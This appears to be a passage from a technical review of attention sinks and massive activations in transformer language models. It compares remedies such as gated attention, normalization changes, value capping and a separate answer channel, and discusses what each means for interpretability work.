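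Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss still needs the first token because its learned logit has no value vector and so cannot supply a constant output. The failure of softmax-1 in GPT-2 fits this explanation. Neither analysis compares gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model that lacks the learned logit, so the logit's effect on loss is also unclear.

Replacing softmax altogether is a more drastic option. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, single-layer models with ReLU attention solved the trigger task about as accurately as softmax models and formed no sinks, but the task is artificial.

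### Gated attention

A gated head first computes its usual output and then multiplies it by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's normalized vector $x_t$:

$$o_t=\sigma(W_g x_t)\odot\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}v_j.$$

When the gate is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends. Qiu, Wang and colleagues compared more than 30 variants. The results below are for a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

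| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per output coordinate | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Independent of the input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Limited to 0.5–1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate has to depend on the current token, differ between heads and be able to close almost completely. Gating the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left a substantial sink, which is further evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations.

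Removing sinks cannot explain all of the improvement in perplexity, because the gate limited to 0.5–1 also lowered perplexity while leaving the sink nearly intact. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity that the gate adds between two linear maps. Extra parameters are a less likely explanation, since one gate per head adds only 1.6 million, while adding 400 million as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.964. Gating also helped in longer training, lowering perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 in a 1.7B dense model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

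In the 7B models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, adding one gate per head cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 186 and left perplexity at 10.1. In a 2B model that Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained on 120 billion tokens, gating cut it only from about 6,000 to 2,800. The remaining peak may be an outlier feature they call a residual sink, since they report that the outliers left after gating are mainly of this kind. Qwen3-Next, a released model with gated attention, shows the same pattern at a smaller scale. In their measurements, its residual stream never exceeds 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than the others across tokens.

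### Normalization, clipping and optimizers

Changing the normalization can also suppress massive activations, but the reported cost varies. In the 7B models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, both DynamicTanh and an extra RMSNorm on each block's output greatly reduced the peak without harming perplexity. DynamicTanh did much worse in the 2B models of Qiu, Huang and colleagues:

| Change to the 2B model | Largest activation | Final loss |
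|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Values capped at 100 | training diverged | |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and DynamicTanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

The learning rate may explain the disagreement over DynamicTanh. Without gating, the 2B model with DynamicTanh trained stably only at a rate of 0.0005, about a ninth of the standard model's 0.0043. The 7B models used 0.0003, so a design that is stable only at low learning rates would have been at little disadvantage there.

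Capping values at 100 made training diverge in a model without gates, but a model with gates trained with a cap of 10 and finished with a slightly lower loss than the standard model. A cap that low rules out massive activations by the usual definition.

GatedNorm adds a small gate after each RMSNorm, so the model can shrink the other coordinates without relying on a large outlier. It therefore mainly addresses outlier features. With both GatedNorm and gated attention, the 2B model had a lower peak activation and lower loss than with gated attention alone.

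Changing the optimizer is a weaker remedy for the first-token spike, since OrthoAdam alone left most of it in place. Ordinary training settings can also shrink massive activations, but they often make the model worse. In the 7B experiments, cutting the learning rate to a quarter lowered the peak from 3,818 to 1,447 and raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8. Using heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 lowered the peak to 291, with a perplexity of 11.3. V-scale avoids this loss of quality, at least in models of up to 1B parameters.

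A new architecture can also make the problem worse. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) compared LLaMA-3.2-1B with a version that combines its layers' outputs differently and applies a second normalization to the result. The modified model had stronger sinks and larger outliers.

### A separate channel for the answer

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has two jobs, storing intermediate results and holding the final answer. His Ledger Residuals design splits the stream into a scratch vector $D$ and an answer vector $C$. Block $\ell$ reads

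$$u_\ell=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(D_{\ell-1}+\lambda_\ell\odot C_{\ell-1})$$

and writes its result to $D$, from which it can also erase old content. The model then adds a learned share of $D$ to the answer:

$$C_\ell=C_{\ell-1}+c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

Here $\lambda_\ell$ controls how much of $C$ the block reads, $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the logits come from $C$ alone. If the double role causes massive activations, $C$ should be free of them.

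Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. For the larger size, the table describes the coordinate with the highest average magnitude. The size ratio is that coordinate's average magnitude divided by the median coordinate's average. The first-token ratio is the same coordinate's magnitude at the first token divided by its average over all tokens.

| Vector | Size ratio | First-token ratio |
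|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Residual stream, queries and keys normalized | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Scratch vector $D$ | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Answer vector $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Answer vector $C$, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier in $C$ was smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated at the first token. Making the penalty on writing to $C$ six times stronger concentrated it further. Vemula concludes that massive activations serve a function, because the model rebuilds them in whichever vector it decodes from.

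The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the outlier may have been copied into $C$ along with everything else in $D$, without serving any purpose there. This is plausible because the model forms $C$ by adding transformed copies of $D$, the map $P$ starts out as the identity, and coordinate 22 dominates both vectors.

It is also doubtful that these outliers are massive activations in the usual sense. In the standard model, the leading coordinate is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which is how an outlier feature behaves. In LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token has massive activations, the first-token ratio in a text of 100 tokens would be above 90. Vemula also trained only one model per configuration. The larger models were probably undertrained, since their perplexity was about 56, compared with 41 for the smaller ones.

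This result is consistent with the attention-bias experiment. There, extra keys and values give each head an alternative to using the first token as a sink. Ledger Residuals keep ordinary softmax attention, which lacks that alternative. Together, the experiments suggest that the cause lies in attention and that giving the answer its own vector does not address it.

### What would this offer interpretability?

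With an extra learned key and value, a head's constant output no longer has to come from a real token. If $a'_t$ is the attention to the extra pair, the output is $a'_t v'+\sum_j a_{tj}v_j$, so direct logit attribution can report the $a'_t v'$ term separately without identifying the sink tokens. Patching should also become simpler, because moving a full stop would no longer move a massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that attention maps would also be easier to interpret.

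Gated attention makes it easy to see when a head is off, but it makes attention maps harder to interpret. A head may attend strongly to a name and still write nothing because its gate is closed. Attribution by source token remains exact if the researcher holds the gate fixed, as with the normalization scale. But in patching, a change to the current token's vector can alter both the gate and the attention pattern, so the researcher would have to patch each separately to know which matters.

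How much SAEs benefit from training a model without massive activations depends on whether the remaining outlier features still dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs only on models with ordinary attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues have released models with gated attention, so repeating the seed comparison on a gated model and an ungated counterpart would measure the benefit directly.

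The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that people already use still have the spikes, and their heads learned their queries and keys with the spikes present. Adding a gate or an extra key to such a model would not remove the spikes without further training. A circuit found in a gated model may also differ from its counterpart in Llama, because a gate could switch off a head that Llama switches off through a sink.
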